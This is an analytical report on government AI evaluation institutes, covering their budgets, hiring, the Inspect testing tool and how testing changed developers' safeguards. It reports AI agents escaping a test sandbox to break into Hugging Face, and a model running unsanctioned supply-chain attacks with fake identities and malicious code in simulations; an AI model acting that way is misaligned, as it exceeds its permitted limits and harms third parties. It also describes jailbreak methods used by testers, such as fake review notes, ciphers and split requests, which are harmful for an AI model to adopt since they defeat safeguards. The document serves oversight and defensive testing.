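In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name omitted "safety" (MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025), which the network explained as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and a more technical title probably made it easier for the Trump administration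 to stay involved.

The United States did take part in the work that followed. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on for automated evaluations, along with questions they had not settled. NIST announced the list in Washington under the title *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July the members presented the network's first full guidance document at a meeting in Seoul.

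*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It advises them to decide before a test what they want to measure and why, and to read some of the questions themselves instead of trusting a benchmark's description. To find the limit of a model's ability, they should adapt the instructions to each model but score all models the same way. They should also check automated grading against human judgement on a sample of answers, which the disagreements in the 2025 exercise had shown to be necessary.

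The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and expert-level skills, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the design of new evaluations. Most of the British institute's important findings come from those kinds of work, including its simulated attacks and its experiments with biology novices. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and it plans to cover agents next. The guidance may raise the standard of ordinary testing, but it adds little for institutes that already test frontier models.

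Three members also published short papers on open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI product, including its tools and data, instead of the model alone.
- Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test.
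- France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer study is worthwhile.

The Canadian position is more open than the practice of the British and American governments.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

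Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They have to use outside experts to test those models and must report serious incidents. If a developer does not comply, the office can

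- request documents and other information, with a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers;
- evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient;
- demand corrective steps, and in extreme cases restrict a model or remove it from the market;
- impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

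Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI, partly because an evaluation can include access to source code. No published British or American testing agreement gives an institute a comparable right.

### How the office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries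 of their training data and had not joined informal talks with it.

The office soon faced a harder case. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*).

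Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. On 6 November the office sent them more specific questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what mandatory reporting can reveal.

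The law also may not cover these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not apply to agents that escaped during a test. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply inside the test environment, but argued that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers begin only at release, while the British institute's voluntary access is most useful before it. If the official is right, developers have a legal reason to secure their tests as carefully as their products.

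The office also needs people who can check the answers it receives. An open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and called for the capacity to verify them. The Commission has begun to build that capacity. A panel of 60 independent scientists now advises the office, whose lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

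The European AI Office can compel developers to answer its questions, though it is still acquiring the means to check their answers, while the British institute can run difficult tests only on models whose developers agree to take part. By late November, the AI Office had used its powers to obtain replies and ask further questions, but had published no finding that a developer had broken the law. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of findings is weak evidence against the legal approach.

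### The International AI Safety Report

The British institute supports the International AI Safety Report, the research review that governments agreed on at the Bletchley summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with about 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the summit in India.

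The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about AI's capabilities, risks and possible protections, and describes where they disagree. It does not recommend policies, which helps governments with different views support it. This also makes its influence hard to trace, because officials can rely on its evidence without adopting any proposal from it.

There is some evidence that policy advisers read the report. The expert group that California's governor commissioned to advise on frontier AI cited it in June 2025. Bengio, who chairs the report, also sits on the scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office, although he was already one of the best-known researchers in the field and might have been chosen anyway. These examples suggest that the report reaches people who write rules, but not that it changed what they wrote.

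## What did the money buy in staff, research grants and software?

By 2026 the UK institute had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, several grant programmes and free testing tools that other governments use. The US centre gets about $10 million a year from Congress and has less than a third as many staff. Most of these sums are budgets or announcements, which are easier to find than records of actual spending.

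### Budgets and spending

The British taskforce began in April 2023 with £100 million. The AI Security Institute now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, with "long-term resourcing commitments". The Treasury's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The science department's annual accounts (DSIT, 2026) include that sum in a research budget that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

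Spread evenly over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million even before inflation. That may not be a cut, because the institute could also receive money from outside the research budget. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

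The same Budget funded new bodies whose work is close to the institute's. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million will go to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million to a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The institute's actual spending is harder to establish. DSIT's accounts divide the department's £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 into main areas such as research funding and broadband. The institute, whose budget is about 0.4% of the total, is not one of them. The £66 million is therefore what the government planned to spend, and actual spending may have differed. That year, for example, a supercomputer project left the department's AI group £21.3 million under its capital budget.

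The *AI Security Institute*'s spending will also become harder to compare over time because it will appear in a different department's accounts. The government's page for the institute now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, and Computer Weekly reported that a minister had confirmed the move in Parliament.

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

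| Body | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | £100 million | From April 2023 | Initial funding, as announced |
| UK institute | £66 million a year | Current | The institute's statement of its budget |
| UK institute | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Spending Review settlement |
| UK institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Addition to earlier funding |
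| US centre | $10 million a year | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | Money from Congress |
| US centre | $10 million | Two years | Loan |
| US centre | $20 million a year | Not yet law | Proposal in a House bill |

Two press comparisons of the bodies' funding give different ratios, but both can be right, depending on the budget figures used. AP reported that the American centre has about one-eighth of the British budget, which fits £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) against $10 million. Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times the American funding, which fits £66 million (about $88 million) against $15 million.

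Some members of Congress want to narrow the gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gives a procedural reason, reporting that House rules stop a bill of this kind from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. That ceiling is currently $20 million, only about a quarter of the British budget.

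### How the UK institute hired specialists

Britain's AI Security Institute says it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May 2024. That month it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people who worked near the big AI companies. By the time the science department published its accounts in July 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

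Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

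Normal recruitment rules would have made such hiring slow. The British civil service usually hires through fair and open competition, overseen by an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the problem that the institute brought to the regulator in 2024. Companies were competing hard for the same specialists, and candidates expected to start work about a week after applying.

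Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already let the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justified it. The science department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

The Commission responded with a pilot of what it calls *class approvals*. A department normally needs the Commission's agreement for each senior appointment that bypasses open competition. Under a class approval, the Commission sets conditions in advance, and the department can then appoint several people without asking about each one. The conditions for the institute specified

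- the types of role it could fill this way;
- technical and behavioural interviews for every candidate;
- regular reports to the Commission on the people it appointed.

The Commission began with a small number of posts and raised the limit once it was satisfied with the institute's reports. It has since extended the method to other organisations, so the institute has also given the British government a faster way to hire scarce specialists.

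The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) is a public register of 33 appointments. The institute reported 15 of them between April and October 2025, at Pay Band 2 (the second tier of the senior civil service) or its equivalent. The 15 included the head of testing, the head of alignment (research on whether AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers.

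All 15 senior hires were temporary appointments approved for 24 months. Every other entry on the register was a secondment, in which an employer lends someone to the government. For example, lawyers joined the competition regulator for five to eight months. There may have been more than 15 senior hires, because the register omits people whose names the government withholds for confidentiality.

### Pay

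In the register, a post counts as Pay Band 2 because of its grade, its salary or both, so a software engineer can appear at a level that usually belongs to senior managers. The institute seems to have used this flexibility to pay specialists competitive salaries without requiring them to run large teams.

The institute still paid less than the companies. Jobs Go Public's *Director AISI* advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500 a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count hiring top technical staff for less than private-sector salaries among the institute's successes. These recruits presumably valued the mission, the access to unreleased models or the experience.

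The American centre has the same difficulty and much less money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to be able to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. It has nonetheless attracted some prominent researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment.

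Open competition protects the public from favouritism and gives unknown candidates a chance. The British exceptions had a drawback, because a fast process that relies on existing networks tends to find people who already know one another. The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, said that the institute had not lowered its standards, and the interviews and published names provide some protection. The exceptions seem reasonable for temporary posts that require skills an interviewer can test, but they would be harder to defend as the institute's permanent way of hiring.

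### Departures and staff numbers

The public record has much more information about who joined the two bodies than about who left. The British register lists appointments but not departures. AP reported that the US centre "has experienced departures" but gave no numbers or destinations, and the centre's director changed repeatedly in 2026. CNA reported in October that officials from the centre would transfer to the White House, so some were moving within government.

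The 24-month approvals that the British institute reported in 2025, which cover at least 15 senior posts, should run out in or around 2027. Some of the people in those posts may stay on new terms, but others will probably return to companies or universities. The institute would then lose knowledge, although people who return to a developer may bring a better understanding of government testing with them.

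The size of the American staff is also uncertain. Transformer put the British staff at more than three times as large as the American. If that comparison counted only the British institute's 100 technical staff, the US centre would have about 30 people. If it counted all British staff, including those in policy and operations, the US figure would be higher.

### Research grants

The UK institute also pays outside researchers through three main programmes. The first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 per project for research on making society more resilient to AI. The institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025, so the grants would have totalled at most £4 million.

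The second is the Challenge Fund, which supports work on preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its size as £5 million, again with a limit of £200,000 per project. The fund could support at least 25 projects if the institute awarded all the money.

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the programme's first 60 projects and a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if none of the money is reserved for later rounds.

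The announced £27 million combines money from the British government and a coalition of partners, and the institute's summary of the announcement does not give the government's share. Elsewhere, the institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, a figure that could also include money from other funders.

All these sums are awards or announcements. Funders usually pay research grants in instalments as the work proceeds, so researchers have probably received less. The three programmes total about £36 million, but that figure includes partners' money as well as public money, and promises as well as payments.

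*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the institute's funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals. This shows high demand and gave the institute a wide choice, but it is little evidence of the quality of the resulting work. The institute's summaries give the numbers of awards and applicants but name no findings. By the end of November 2026, the first Alignment Project teams had been public for only nine months, which is often too short to hire researchers, run experiments and publish. The 20 systemic safety projects are older, so it is fair to expect results from them by now.

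Commentators disagree about whether the institute should fund research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should avoid becoming a research funder so that it doesn't overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset. The people best able to judge those thousands of proposals are also the people who test models. Britain already has a large research funder, UK Research and Innovation, which spent £9.65 billion in 2025–26. The Alignment Project's total is less than 0.3% of that.

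One argument for the grants is that a general funder has few staff who know which problems in AI safety matter most. Another is that grants reach researchers who would never join the civil service or move to London. The institute would keep both benefits if it chose the research questions and left most of the administration to an established funder.

### Inspect and the other released tools

The AI Security Institute published Inspect, its software for testing language models, in April 2024. It is open source, so anyone can use and change the code for free. Without shared software, each team of evaluators has to write its own program to send questions to a model, run any tools the model calls, grade the answers and store the results. Small differences between these programs can change a model's score.

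A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the tasks and the correct answers, the *solver* determines how the model works on a task, and the *scorer* marks the result. The following example, written in the programming language Python, is a very easy version of the capture-the-flag tasks that the institute uses in its cyber evaluations:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
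from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, use_tools
from inspect_ai.tool import bash

@task
def find_the_code_word():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(
                input="A file in this folder contains a code word. "
                      "Find it and report it.",
                target="heron-42",
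                files={"old/list.txt": "The code word is heron-42."},
            )
        ],
        solver=[use_tools(bash(timeout=60)), generate()],
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=10,
        token_limit=20000,
    )
```

The `input` is the instruction that the model receives, and the `target` is the correct answer. Inspect puts the file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment on the tester's computer, so that the model's commands should not affect anything else. The `solver` line lets the model type commands, read the results and continue until it has an answer. A model would typically list the files, open the "old" folder, read the text and report the code word.

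The scorer, `includes()`, checks whether the code word appears in the final answer. The setting `epochs=10` repeats the task ten times, as the institute normally does, and `token_limit` caps how much text the model can use in each attempt. If the model finds the word in eight of the ten attempts, the score is 0.8. Inspect also saves a log of each attempt, so a person can read what the model did.

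The scorer in this example only looks for the text "heron-42", so it would wrongly pass the answer "I am sure that it is not heron-42." Inspect also lets a second model grade the answers, which is more flexible but introduces other errors. In the international tests of AI agents, for example, the grading models often disagreed with people. Inspect makes tests easier to run and repeat, but evaluators still have to design them well.

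The institute has added other tools since 2024. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Beaumont also lists InspectSandbox for running tests in isolated environments, InspectCyber for hacking tests, and ControlArena, which was the newest release at the end of 2025. ControlArena supports experiments on *control*, which the institute defines as overseeing AI systems and limiting their behaviour even if they are somewhat misaligned.

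Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and calls them "the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools". That is a narrow category, since few governments have released any. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are outside the institute, report more specifically that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps paying for its upkeep, which would lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones an advantage.

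Inspect may be the institute's best-value product. Each new user adds little to its cost, and an evaluator in Japan or Kenya can use it without a security clearance or an agreement with a developer. Its benefit is harder to measure, because those evaluators would otherwise have written their own software or adopted another tool. Most likely, it saves them time and makes their results easier to compare.

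### Public computing

The institute says it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. This includes the AI Research Resource, which is a group of supercomputers for British researchers, and a programme to build a much faster machine. Isambard-AI, one of the most important supercomputers in the group, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The government has committed £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold.

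The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that many researchers share, so it isn't part of the institute's budget. Priority access to them is still valuable because, although closed models normally run on their developers' computers, testers need access to powerful chips to modify an open-weight model or run one privately.

Running a finished test on a closed model can be cheap. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy network would have cost about $2,000, but building the network took months of skilled work. Most of the cost of such a test is therefore likely to be people's time.

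### Cost per technical employee

Dividing the British budget by the number of technical staff gives a rough measure of cost:

£66 million ÷ 100 = £660,000 a year per technical employee

This figure is probably too high, because the institute has "100+" technical staff. With 120, it would be £550,000. The calculation also uses the budget, not actual spending, so an underspend would lower the figure further.

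Salaries account for only part of the cost. If all 100 people earned £162,500, the top of the range advertised for the director, their pay would come to about £16 million, or a quarter of the budget. Pensions and employer taxes would add to that, but the total would still be well under half. The remainder has to cover

- policy, operations and strategy staff, whom the calculation leaves out of the headcount;
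- outside companies, such as the one that helped to build Zero Energy;
- large experiments, including the study of political persuasion, which had more than 76,000 participants;
- the government's share of the research grants, if the £66 million includes them.

The calculation also leaves out the supercomputers, which other public budgets pay for, and the unreleased models and engineers' time that developers contribute. Including these would raise the cost per technical employee. The calculation does include the grants, and excluding them would lower the figure.

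The same calculation for the US centre is even less certain because its staff number is an estimate from Transformer's ratio. With $15 million and about 30 staff, the cost would be $500,000 (roughly £375,000) per person. The centre probably cannot afford many contractors, grants or large human studies, which would explain much of the difference.

The American total counts completed evaluations and the British total counts models tested, so the centre's lower cost per person does not show that it is more efficient. Completing more than 40 evaluations is still impressive on such a small budget.

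## Did the testing change what developers did?

The testing did change developers' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described repairing flaws that government testers found. The evidence for wider influence is weaker. The safeguards on the best-protected models became much harder to break between 2024 and 2025, but mainly because companies invested more in them. There is no public record of a developer delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding.

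### Repairs the developers have described

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), staff at the US centre found two new security flaws in it in July 2025. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session, then impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

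The centre's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

This is one of the few accounts that include who found the flaws, what they were and how quickly they were fixed. NIST also credits the centre's research for the companies' security improvements. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the centre's staff learn how the system worked, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, and the flaws were in the public product until they were fixed.

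The British testers worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 they attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training for the classifiers that screen conversations. OpenAI says it "triaged" all the reports, meaning it assessed them and decided what to do, but it does not say it repaired every flaw.

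Several of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. A tester who examined only the model would have missed them.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness that the testers found. Testers could get material past the filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection in response.

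The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a form the filters did not recognise. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the decision to the severity of the jailbreak. The redesign is stronger evidence of influence than a patch would have been, because it takes more engineering work and a company has little reason to do it for show.

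Anthropic does not say which government's testers found which flaw, so outsiders cannot divide the credit between them. The company was still responding to one of the jailbreaks when it published its post. The testers had produced that jailbreak with an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

### Larger totals, fewer details

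Officials have made larger claims with less supporting detail. Beaumont writes that the UK institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that developers had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release (Parallel Parliament). He did not say how many, how serious they were or which models had them. His statement can cover only some of the repairs, because Anthropic reports that testers found flaws both before and after deployment.

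Beaumont also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with Gray Swan AI, a security company. It makes little sense to add these to the dozens found with developers, because the exercise drew on a public competition and the total presumably counts many similar successful attacks. It is also unclear from the total how many of the weaknesses developers fixed.

No agreed scale of severity exists that would make such totals comparable. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out four criteria for scoring a jailbreak:

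- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer;
- how many different harmful tasks it works on;
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

On such a scale, one universal jailbreak could matter more than twenty narrow bypasses. The official totals treat them alike.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK institute's most quoted safeguard result compares two leading systems that developers released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Expert testers tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the second, where they had to invent a new attack. The UK government described this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

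Both systems still failed, as has every system the institute has tested. The comparison also covers only one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects. In Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher on the institute's safeguards team, the times vary widely:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
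| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Someone who wanted help with a different kind of harm could therefore have found the better-defended model no harder to break than the older system. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers' skill and how much they know about the system. Novices would probably need far longer, but they can copy a jailbreak that an expert has posted online. A model that complies with a harmful request does not necessarily give a correct answer, so attack time measures how strong the safeguards are, not how dangerous the model would be without them.

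AISI gives the companies most of the credit for the rise. It attributes the progress to additional layers of safeguards, such as OpenAI's training methods and Anthropic's filters, and to greater effort in finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Government testers contributed directly to finding and fixing these jailbreaks. They also helped improve Anthropic's filters, though the company had already built early versions when it asked the testers to attack them.

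Greater capability does little to explain why some models are harder to trick. Using data from the Gray Swan competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a standard science test and its resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Companies therefore have to build strong safeguards deliberately and cannot rely on more capable models being harder to attack.

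The companies also did a lot of testing without the institutes. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of such testing on its biological safeguards, across three campaigns, as well as work with other outside partners. The UK institute has not published its hours, so the two efforts cannot be compared by size.

The people who measured the improvement had also helped to produce it. If a developer strengthens a system against one team's attacks, that team will find the system harder to break, but another team with different methods might not. The testers' own progress also makes systems easier to break. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. An attacker with that technique might need less than seven hours.

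The institutes probably caused less than half of the 40-fold rise. Their contribution was still useful because the jailbreaks they reported opened up whole categories of harmful requests.

### What other testers found on the same models

Other testers might have found some of these flaws. Anthropic says that public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. The attack on ChatGPT Agent required that kind of knowledge, in both conventional hacking and AI.

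OpenAI also let the British testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this access, the testers found some failures that OpenAI acknowledges would be much harder for a malicious user to discover. The repairs therefore included weaknesses that a bug hunter would probably have missed, and some that criminals might never have reached. By the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

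Company researchers have sometimes found problems that government testers had not reported. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US centre had apparently tested the model days earlier. Its staff may have missed the method, or they may have seen something similar and judged it minor.

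The second possibility is plausible. When Anthropic repeated the test, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried on the exploit could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because it sells the model, but others could test the OpenAI models on its list.

The institutes' tests of dangerous capabilities have mostly confirmed what developers had already concluded. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. Sol later failed every attempt at the UK institute's Zero Energy simulation. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra critical before the institute's result. Independent confirmation helps people who do not trust the company, but it gives the company little reason to act differently.

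METR, the non-profit evaluator, is harder to compare. Anthropic lists it alongside the two government institutes among the outside organisations that have tested its models. In August 2026 the company also planned to have METR review the incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems, so developers do have private testers available. But METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, and those results don't show whether it would have found the same weaknesses in the filters.

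Accidents during testing have also changed developers' practice. In late July 2026, a failure of the UK institute's controls let models from OpenAI and another company go beyond the permitted limits of a cyber test. Irregular, a private testing company, also had an incident with OpenAI models in the same period. In response, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it works with all outside testers, including when they may give a model internet access, how they handle passwords and what should make them stop a test.

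### Did a finding ever stop a release?

The closest case of testing changing what a developer did is GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model in stages at the White House's request, starting with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). The US centre then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

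The administration asked for the limits because of concerns about cybersecurity (Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), and the additional testing came afterwards. No public account names a result from the centre that caused the restriction. The centre's work seems to have helped end the restriction by giving officials enough confidence to accept a wide release.

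Accounts conflict on whether the government gave OpenAI permission for the release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". If the official is right, OpenAI narrowed its release at the government's request, and the centre had no formal part in the decision. Altman's account suggests that the reviewers had more influence, but neither he nor the centre has said what the concerns were.

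The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a much more forceful intervention, and it too began outside the institutes. The US government applied export controls on 12 June after it learned of the Amazon report. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the centre tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

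OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the UK institute found in pre-release tests that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers had asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, but in 29.2% of runs it attacked the supply chain, the shared software on which other programs depend (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

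OpenAI released Astra in early September, and the institute published its finding on the 28th. OpenAI has not publicly attributed any change to this test. This does not prove that it ignored the result, because the testers had switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour, and the company may have strengthened other controls in private.

The institute also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and required extra security checks for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute's results may have influenced those measures, but OpenAI has not said so, and it had already taken a similar approach with the previous Astra model.

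Testing could have delayed a release without the public knowing. A developer that postponed a launch by a week to repair a jailbreak would have little reason to announce it, and the institutes do not comment on most of their tests. Some of the repairs to GPT-5's safeguards, made in the three months before its release, may have affected its timing. But the lack of any public example of a delay after three years of testing suggests that test findings affect a model's safeguards much more than the decision to release it.

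### Effects on government advice

The clearest effect on British officials came in December 2026, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) based new advice on the Zero Energy results. Besides telling organisations to review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, it advised them to

- remove systems from the internet if they do not need to be there;
- install security updates within hours instead of days;
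- monitor their networks continuously for signs of a break-in;
- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor;
- keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that only the urgency was new. Help Net Security likewise noted that the advice largely matched what agencies in the US and elsewhere already recommended. Organisations would therefore have received similar recommendations without the institute.

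They might even have received them at about the same time. In the week before the announcement, a large AI-assisted cyberattack had disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, giving officials another reason to issue a warning. Security agencies can also act on what developers publish. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, advised organisations to review their defences after Anthropic published its own report on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

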